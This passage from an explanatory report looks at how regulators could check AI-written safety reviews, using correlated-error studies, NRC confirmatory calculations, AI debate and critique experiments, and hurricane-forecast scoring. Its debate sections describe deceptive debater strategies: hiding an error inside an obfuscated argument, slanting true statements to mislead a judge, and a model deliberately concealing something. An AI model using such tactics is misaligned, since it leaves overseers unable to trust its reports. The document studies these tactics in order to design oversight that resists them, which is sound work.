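- On TriviaQA, which asks for facts in the model's own words, a stronger checker helped. Pairs with a large gap in ability averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small gap 0.59.
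- On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap in ability made no clear difference.

A likely explanation is that a model can recognise a wrong option that misled another of similar size, but cannot supply a fact that neither has learned. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the score was 0.42, which is worse than chance. The two models had almost the same accuracy and probably lacked much of the same knowledge.

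The study also compared reading an answer with doing the work again. On the maths problems, the surprise score averaged 0.62, while having the second model solve each problem and comparing the results scored 0.90. On MMLU the two methods were about equal. This suggests that re-derivation is worth the extra work mainly for multi-step tasks, such as the review's calculations. However, the largest models in the study had only about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading system has, and the researchers did not test a checker weaker than the model that wrote the answer.

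### Confirmatory calculations at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Nuclear regulators were repeating other people's calculations long before language models existed. When a company applies to use a new reactor fuel, it submits its own computer analysis of how the fuel will behave. NRC staff may then analyse the same situations with the agency's own programs, which engineers call codes. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes four areas in which they do this:

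- *Fuel performance.* A code called FAST calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel and its metal cladding.
- *Heat and coolant flow.* TRACE simulates accidents such as a loss of coolant. Staff use the results to check that the cladding stays below its limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- *Neutron behaviour.* SCALE and PARCS calculate the reactor's power and the heat that the fuel still gives off after shutdown.
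- *Severe accidents.* MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and another code converts this into radiation doses.

Staff also vary the inputs to see which ones affect safety most, and concentrate their review on those. The calculations are optional, so the agency can save them for cases where the safety margin is small or the design is new.

The NRC's codes are separate from the applicant's, but they rely on some of the same data. To model new fuels designed to withstand accidents better, the NRC needs measurements of how the materials behave. It is seeking them from the Department of Energy, the Electric Power Research Institute (an industry research body), and the fuel vendors. If a vendor has overstated the melting point of its cladding, both the vendor's code and the NRC's FAST code may show the fuel to be safe. Their agreement would not be evidence that the melting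 point was right, so an independent laboratory would have to measure it.

The NRC also gives its heat and coolant codes to partner countries, which test them and report errors. This probably makes the codes more reliable, but any error that nobody finds will affect every regulator that uses them.

A regulator reviewing AI-written work could copy this arrangement. A code that engineers have tested against experiments for decades is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. But somebody has to describe the plant to the code, choose which accidents to simulate and notice when the output makes no sense. If the regulator lets an AI system do that too, the AI may reintroduce the errors that the separate code was meant to catch.

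### The 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication

Freivalds' check can confirm one matrix product, but showing that a multiplication method is faster at every large size takes a proof. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The exponent ω is 3 for the school method, and decades of research had reduced it to about 2.371. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the 13-page proof came with a Lean formalisation but was non-constructive, meaning it showed that faster methods exist without giving one.

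Outside researchers produced their own versions within weeks. Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026) published a different proof that also constructs an algorithm, in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) simplified OpenAI's argument. OpenAI's result covered the complex numbers, while Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) proved it for every field (any number system with the usual rules of arithmetic) in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also proved it for every field and showed that these techniques cannot give an exponent below 9/4.

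Pass's proof uses polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². It combines several of them so that c multiplications give c + 2 useful products, at the cost of making some of the inputs slightly longer. Repeating the trick in many variables increases the saving. For any whole number c of at least 2, the method can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

Anyone with a calculator can check the last step. When c is 10, the formula gives about 2.367, already below the old record, and when c is 1,000 it gives about 2.251. Confirming that the formula itself is right requires reading the proof.

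These proofs are not fully independent of OpenAI's. Pass starts from one of OpenAI's lemmas (a smaller result used in a proof), and Doğan and colleagues use some of its constructions. But Pass's paper is self-contained and avoids the abstract theory OpenAI relied on, so a mistake in applying that theory would not affect Pass's proof. The researchers also had to write out their reasoning, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two models giving the same answer to a multiple-choice question.

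The method is faster only for impossibly large matrices, so it has no practical use and nobody can confirm the saving by running it. The new proofs also cover only half of OpenAI's final result. The other half, a November proof that no method can beat 9/4, relies on Lean instead of a second derivation. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs after a sign error was found, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

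Several expert teams worked on the 9/4 bound without being asked because it answered a famous question. No one is likely to do this for the safety review of a single chemical plant, so the regulator would have to pay for it.

### When two results differ and nobody can settle it

If two systems answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is useful even to a reviewer who cannot tell which. If they disagree on 38 of the 400 claims, they have made at least 38 errors between them, so one of them has made at least 19. This is only a minimum, because both systems can make the same error. If each made 20 errors and those errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would disagree on about 15 claims, and a reviewer could infer only that one system had made at least eight errors.

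A majority vote does not reliably identify the right answer. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and none did appreciably better than always using the best one. Rejecting every disputed claim does not solve the problem either, because if the two systems are equally accurate, the review is right in about half of the disputes.

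The reviewer can start by checking whether the disagreement affects the decision. If one system gives a peak pressure of 7 bar, the other gives 9 and the limit is 12, the plant passes either way. If the second figure is 13, the outcome depends on which system is right, and the reviewer should treat the safety of the vessel as unproven. This may reject a safe vessel, but the applicant can respond with better evidence.

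Staff can then look for the first point at which the two calculations differ. If, for example, one system used a wall thickness of 12 mm and the other used 10 mm, an inspector can measure the wall with a gauge. If the inputs match and the equations differ, staff probably need a specialist, but they can now ask a much narrower question.

Sometimes the record that staff use as a reference is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. So if several systems contradict a plant record in the same way, staff should check the record before concluding that the systems are wrong.

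### Relying on the same few suppliers

Choosing the second model from another company does not help much. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading and small open-weight models was only 0.07. A small model may therefore catch errors that a leading one would miss, but it will also raise many false alarms.

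Models sold under different brand names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. If a regulator bought both, the second would add very little as a check on the first.

The way models write may better indicate how independent they are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. On ten separate tests, the pairs that differed most by this measure still shared more errors than chance would explain, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The researchers did not test whether choosing models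 by this measure makes a combined system more accurate.

A regulator can also measure the correlation between the two systems' errors. Suppose it gives both systems 100 claims whose answers it already knows, and each gets five wrong. If their errors are independent, they will probably have none in common, but with a correlation of 0.6 they will share about three. A test this small measures the correlation only roughly, but that can be enough to show that a second system adds little.

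Dependence on a few suppliers becomes a wider problem when the applicant, its consultants and the regulator all use similar models. An error in the application can then pass every check and recur at other plants. Shared errors can also lead several bodies to refuse the same sound application. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job candidates and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of candidates got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Some of them may have been weak, so error may not explain the whole difference, but a candidate whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances.

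Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends using AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. A regulator could also require consultants to disclose which models they used. For decisive claims, it would be safer to include at least one check that does not depend on a language model, such as a bounding calculation, an established engineering code or a measurement at the plant.

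## Adversarial review: letting opposing sides expose the flaws

Two AI systems that disagree about a peak pressure can largely work out why by attacking each other's reasoning until the dispute comes down to something staff can look up, such as the thickness of a wall. In this procedure, which AI researchers call debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*.

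### How a dispute narrows to one point

Two AI systems see the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One inference in the illustrative review is that the pressure control and the shutdown valve are unlikely to fail together. An opponent objects that both use the same power supply. The system replies that the valve has a backup battery, and the opponent answers that technicians removed the battery in May. The reviewer now only has to read the May maintenance log, which takes minutes, whereas checking the whole inference would take about seven hours.

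This dispute leaves out most of what could be said about the two failures. Irving and colleagues compare the possible arguments to a tree and a debate to a single branch. One branch can be enough because each side chooses its strongest reply at every turn. If the opponent had a better objection than the power supply, it would have raised that instead, though this reasoning fails if the opponent argues badly.

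Counting primes shows how far the narrowing can go. Suppose a system's answer is that there are 168 primes below 1,000. It must also give the number below 500. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. The system splits that half again, and after about ten splits only one number is left. Apart from adding and subtracting counts, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A range up to a trillion takes about 40 splits.

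Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve, while a judge who receives a single answer with supporting evidence can settle questions that are quick to check. Each further round of argument extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Interactive proofs cover the same problems, but they require the verifier to ask random questions, whereas in a debate the opponent challenges the answer.

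The theorem assumes that both sides argue perfectly and that the judge is always right about the final small statement. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, because people and real AI systems meet neither condition. For ordinary questions, their case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which only experiments can test.

Debate also needs somebody to argue for the truth. In the original proposal, neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The hope is that competition makes honesty the best strategy. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so the judge always hears someone argue for the truth. A regulator has no such guarantee, because if the opponent shares the system's mistake, as models with correlated errors often do, nobody will raise it.

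The first experiment used handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge, the same kind that Guan and colleagues later used. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when the dishonest side had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4 per cent when it could change its answer during the debate. A regulator should therefore require both sides to write down their answers before they argue.

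The debaters in this experiment could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. The equivalent for a safety review is original records that the reviewer can open. If the applicant's system can also write the maintenance log, the reviewer has no reliable record for settling the dispute about the battery.

### Critiques without a debate

A regulator can get some of the benefit with less effort by having one AI system criticise the review and letting staff decide whether each objection is right. A critic can also point out omissions, which random sampling cannot find. For example, if the critic thinks of flooding, it can object that the review ignores flooding even though the site is on a flood plain, and staff can check whether that is true.

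Suppose 20 of the 400 claims in the illustrative review are wrong. A critic objects to 16 of them, and also mistakenly objects to 19 (5 per cent) of the 380 correct claims. At three hours each, staff can settle these 35 objections in 105 of their 120 hours, leaving four errors undetected. A random sample of 40 claims would find only two of the 20 errors on average. But if the critic objects to 10 per cent of the correct claims, staff would need 162 hours to settle all 54 objections, so they would have to choose which to ignore.

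In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critiques with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the model defending its answer, while false rejection stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

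In the other two pairings, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often after hearing from a critic, and summarised its objection instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers chose tasks with answers a computer can check. Still, a regulator could easily test their two conditions in advance. It could give the critic and its own staff 50 old claims with known answers, then see whether the critic finds errors that staff miss and whether staff open the records before agreeing with it.

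AI critiques can help people find flaws, but they sometimes describe flaws that do not exist. Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) that found both effects in critiques of summaries and computer code. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are better critics.

### Experiments with human judges

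A reviewer who questions the AI system that wrote an analysis is already using a procedure researchers call consultancy. One AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and a judge questions the AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that people deciding whether to accept a model's answer are often in the judge's position. Experiments on debate use consultancy as the baseline and usually assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time.

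Early results on debate were mixed, according to the history in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges all the information, the judges no longer did consistently better with debate than by answering directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. That would still be useful to a regulator whose staff have every document but no time to read them all.

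In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, then either heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or questioned a single copy that argued for one side. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the copies could cite scientific sources.

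Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptical people. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptical group more accurate, possibly because it moved people in whichever direction the consultant argued.

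In the study's consultancies, people ended up agreeing with a wrong consultant in about 144 of 230 sessions, a false acceptance rate of 63 per cent. When the consultant was right, they rejected its answer in about 35 of 218 sessions, or 16 per cent. About half of the people who started with the right answer and then met a wrong consultant gave up their answer. A reviewer who interrogates the system alone may therefore become more confident in a wrong analysis.

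Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants in total. In the main debate version, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy version, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

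The starting figure is below 50 per cent partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, people scored only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 people, so the final figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, so comparing improvements makes debate look better than comparing final scores does.

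Combining several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, and the groups did not meet to vote. In the groups that did meet, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. More confident participants tended to be right more often, but among roughly the most confident quarter, one in four was still wrong.

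### The distance from a licensing standard

None of these accuracy rates would be high enough for licensing. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications, 50 of which rest on flawed analyses, and its reviewers are equally accurate on flawed and sound analyses. The table shows the results at the accuracy rates in the two studies, and at 98 per cent for comparison.

| Accuracy | Flawed applications approved (of 50) | Sound applications refused (of 950) |
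|---|---|---|
| 57.6%: individuals after debate, Carro and colleagues | 21 | 403 |
| 65.3%: confidence-weighted votes, Carro and colleagues | 17 | 330 |
| 70.1%: individuals after debate, Rahman and colleagues | 15 | 284 |
| 98%: for comparison | 1 | 19 |

Compared with approving everything unread, debate at 70.1 per cent accuracy would stop 35 of the flawed applications but wrongly refuse 284 others. That might be worthwhile as a first filter if staff rechecked everything it rejected, but not as the final decision.

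The participants were members of the public who read a few hundred words and decided within minutes. A trained inspector with three hours and access to the original records should do better, though neither study measured how much better. But the questions were simple. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were difficult because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because answering them took many steps of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

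### When the judge is an AI system

A regulator short of staff might let an AI system judge the debates as well. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models, using the same statements and debates. The table shows how often some of them were right when not instructed to adopt a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
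| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges were far more accurate than the human participants, but mainly because their training had covered the facts. That advantage disappears on a question about one particular plant, because no model's training has covered it. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model with high scores on general knowledge would judge a licensing dispute well.

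Panels of AI judges brought little improvement. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. They scored so low because they had been told to start from a true or a false belief. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion helped only when the panel mixed different models, and with seven such judges accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

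Another approach is to make the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagree look for the premise on which their dispute depends, and each may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent with ordinary debate. The judge often only has to confirm an agreement, so the result depends mainly on how good the two models are, and also on their honesty. If both settle on the wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Cooperation is therefore a reasonable way to resolve accidental differences between two calculations, but a poor defence against a model that is deliberately concealing something.

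Many regulatory questions have no answer key, which makes answers to them even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a bad one. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements in which the researchers expressed strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50 per cent they would get by guessing.

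With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The comparison with humans is also slightly uneven because, as a reader of the online post about *TASTE* noted, the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models apparently could not. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Still, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Success on those general tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge for a regulator whether a safety argument is convincing overall.

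### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can keep an argument from being settled by splitting a simple false claim into many complicated ones, with the error somewhere among them. The honest side may know that an error exists but be unable to find it, so the judge sees only a long argument with no identified flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

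One reply is to forbid the splitting. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out rules under which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a large safety review, this may be about as much work as the regulator was trying to avoid.

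Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then argue that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a flaw in the argument, the estimator wins.

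A simplified example shows why this makes an error harder to hide. Suppose a plant is safe only if 50 claims are all true, and one of them is false. The estimator cannot tell which one, but gives each a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, which is far too low for a licence. To win, the prover cannot rely on complexity alone and has to produce evidence that particular claims are more than 98 per cent likely to be true, such as a test result for each valve.

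The method also rejects some correct arguments, because it refuses when in doubt. If each of the 50 claims had a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the plant would have about a 95 per cent chance of being safe, but the judge would have to tell 99.9 from 98 per cent for each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only in cases where its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. An honest estimator can, on average, defeat a false argument without this condition.

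A safety case that depends on every link in a long chain may fail the stability condition for the same reason that sampling works poorly on it. A plant with overlapping protections is easier to defend in both procedures because no single claim decides the outcome. The result is still only a mathematical one about idealised debaters. Its first version defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error in the main theorem. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

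### True statements with a slant

An honest debate with a correct verdict can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many true ways to support a conclusion. A debater can choose which facts to present and how to frame and order them, and use that freedom for a purpose unrelated to the question.

Suppose the illustrative plant is safe to operate, and the system correctly says so. To support that conclusion, it gives ten estimates of how fast the pipes wear, each 1 per cent too low. No single error is large enough to matter, but a reviewer who has read all ten estimates may conclude that the plant ages slowly and set the next inspection too late.

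Holland and colleagues study a mathematical model of this problem. A debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge checks disputed ones only to within a certain tolerance, so the debater can shift its reports slightly without losing. The information conveyed by these shifts can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for deviations that persist over several rounds, which means more work for the judge. In the pipe example, if honest errors were equally likely to fall either way, all ten estimates would be too low only about once in 1,000 reviews. The paper measures how much information the debate carries, not whether people act on it, so it is unknown how large the danger is in practice.

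A regulator's staff can ask the opponent to list both the review's errors and any true facts it leaves out that would make a reader more worried. They should also limit the verdict to the question they asked. For example, a debate about whether a plant may operate is not evidence about how often to inspect it.

### Courts, committees, comments and red teams

Public bodies organised disagreement long before AI. Their methods differ in who looks for flaws, what those reviewers can see and who settles the dispute.

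| Form | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing experts in court | Each side has a strong reason to attack the other's evidence | The better-funded side may have the better expert |
| Advisory committee of outside specialists | Members may be able to judge claims that staff cannot | Nobody has the task of attacking the analysis |
| Public comment | Anyone can point out an omission | Commenters may not see confidential records, and staff may receive too many comments to check |
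| Internal red team, which has orders to find flaws | It can see everything before the decision | Its members may lack the same skills as the reviewers |

Courts come closest to debate between AI systems. Irving and colleagues make the comparison because experts in court explain technical points to judges and jurors who know nothing about the subject. But lawyers argue for their client whether or not the client is right, while debaters in the original proposal may choose which answer to defend. The rules for winning also differ, because an AI debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's arguments. This suits a safety case in which every step must hold, but it suits a drug application less well if the evidence is ten modest studies that agree, because refuting one proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can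 attack a weak study only if the applicant has overstated it.

An advisory committee can supply the skill that a judge or a regulator's staff lack, but its members may agree too soon. The results of Carro and colleagues suggest a precaution, though they come from laypeople and AI judges. The chair could collect each member's written verdict and confidence before the members talk, and publish those verdicts with the final advice. The chair could also assign one member to argue against approval.

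Public comment is best at catching omissions, because thousands of people know things that aren't in any file. A neighbour may remember that the site flooded in 1987. AI makes it easier for such people to write a technical objection, but it also lets anyone send 5,000 plausible ones, each of which takes longer to check than to write. A regulator could group comments that make the same point, and require each comment to name the claim it disputes and give evidence against it. The regulator should not require technical evidence, because that would exclude people like the neighbour.

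If nobody on a regulator's staff could have written the review, nobody on its red team could have either. The team can still run AI critics, follow up their objections and look for hidden assumptions. To measure how well the team finds errors, the regulator can have an outsider insert ten false claims into a copy of the review. If the team finds six, it probably misses a good share of similar genuine errors, and genuine errors may be harder to find than invented ones.

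### Whether licensing is lopsided

All of these procedures need someone who is willing and able to object. When a regulator wrongly refuses a licence, the applicant has the data, the experts and a financial reason to contest the decision. When it wrongly approves one, the people at risk may not know anything is wrong. Suppose a regulator makes ten mistakes of each kind. If applicants contest eight of the refusals, outsiders contest one of the approvals, and every challenge succeeds, two wrongful refusals and nine wrongful approvals remain. This suggests that a regulator should direct most of its adversarial review at approvals, since few others will contest them.

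The argument is weaker where applicants do not fight. A small company may run out of money, and a large one may withdraw quietly because it expects to apply again next year. Other people harmed by a refusal are often even less able to object than a plant's neighbours. For example, patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug generally never learn that it would have helped them.

Regulators also face pressure to refuse. After an accident, people ask who approved the plant, whereas a wrongful refusal causes no accident and seldom ends an official's career. A regulator that fears this blame may already refuse too much. The pressure is stronger when the harm would appear soon. A drug that injures many patients within months will show that approving it was a mistake, but a plant whose worst accident might happen once in thousands of years probably will not. The case for extra opposition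 to approvals is therefore strongest for rare and severe harms.

AI could make the contest more even. A residents' group that cannot afford a team of engineers can have a model criticise a 400-claim review in an afternoon. But the group needs the review and the records behind it, which applicants often want to keep confidential. Where the regulator cannot publish them, it could give them to an independent opponent and pay for the work, perhaps from application fees.

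The experiments offer some support for an opponent of this kind. In the pairings where critics helped, they mostly stopped AI judges from accepting wrong answers and did not make the judges reject more right ones. The prover–estimator procedure tends to refuse when in doubt, which is tolerable if the applicant can return with better evidence. For a small applicant that cannot afford another round, the refusal is final, so the regulator would have to tell it exactly which claim failed and what evidence would settle the matter.

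## Trusting a system on its record of results

A debate or a critique still needs a reviewer who can settle the disputed point. Staff can sometimes avoid judging arguments by checking how often the system has been right before. They can compare its past outputs with what later happened, or give it cases whose answers they already know. Neither method requires anyone to understand how the system reached an output.

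### Calibration

When a system gives probabilities, staff can learn little about its accuracy from one prediction. If it gives a pump an 80 per cent chance of lasting the year and the pump fails, the odds may still have been right. Staff need many predictions to tell whether the system's odds are right. A system is calibrated if the events it gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

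Suppose a system gives each of 200 predictions a 90 per cent chance of coming true. If the system is well calibrated, about 180 will come true. If only 140 do, it is overconfident, and staff can treat its "90 per cent" as 70 per cent without knowing what causes the error.

A well-calibrated system can still be no help in making a decision. Suppose that 20 of a plant's 200 valves fail in a year. One system gives every valve a 10 per cent chance of failing. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which valves to replace. Another gives 150 valves a 2 per cent chance and the other 50 a 34 per cent chance. If 3 of the first group and 17 of the second fail, this system is equally well calibrated and much more useful. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a system separates the valves that fail from those that survive. It is the average squared difference between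 the stated probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, so lower is better. The first system scores 0.090 and the second 0.071.

The US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasters in this way. They give each area of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared 664 of these Atlantic forecasts from 2025 with what happened. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day forecasts, areas given a 10 to 30 per cent chance produced cyclones more often than predicted.

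### Hurricane forecasts

The Hurricane Center also relies on an AI model whose reasoning its forecasters cannot follow. It began using AI models operationally in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult. Traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, whereas DeepMind's has learned patterns from past weather and nearly 5,000 storms. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry said of such models in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Google DeepMind's own *WeatherNext* (2026) says it is an open question how the model predicts storms so well from such coarse data.

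The Hurricane Center scores every forecast, so it can trust the model anyway. Every six hours, the Center forecasts a storm's position and strength for up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path. The track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the storm's forecast position and its actual position at that time.

Some storms are easier to predict than others, so staff also compare the error with that of a simple baseline. The baseline knows how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on it:

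skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles (99 km), while the baseline's was 190.6, so the skill was 72 per cent. Errors alone can mislead because they also rise when storms are harder to predict, as they were that year. The official errors for wind strength in the Atlantic were up to 50 per cent above their five-year average, but the baseline's were up to 90 per cent above their own average, and skill stayed near its record high.

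The table shows average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles. Each row compares the official forecast with DeepMind's for the same storms at the same times.

| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
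| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model did better in eight of the ten comparisons. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, however, Hogsett, the Hurricane Center's science officer, says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. He may have had a longer period in mind, since he also warned against judging a new model on a few storms. The five-day Atlantic figures rest on 59 forecasts of at most 11 named storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, so these 59 provide much less evidence than 59 independent cases would.

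The model's lead grew in 2026. By 6 September its five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on wind strength. In October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana, though the Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the Atlantic adds little to the record for 2026. The Hurricane Center published its full scores for 2025 in March 2026, and will probably take as long to publish those for 2026.

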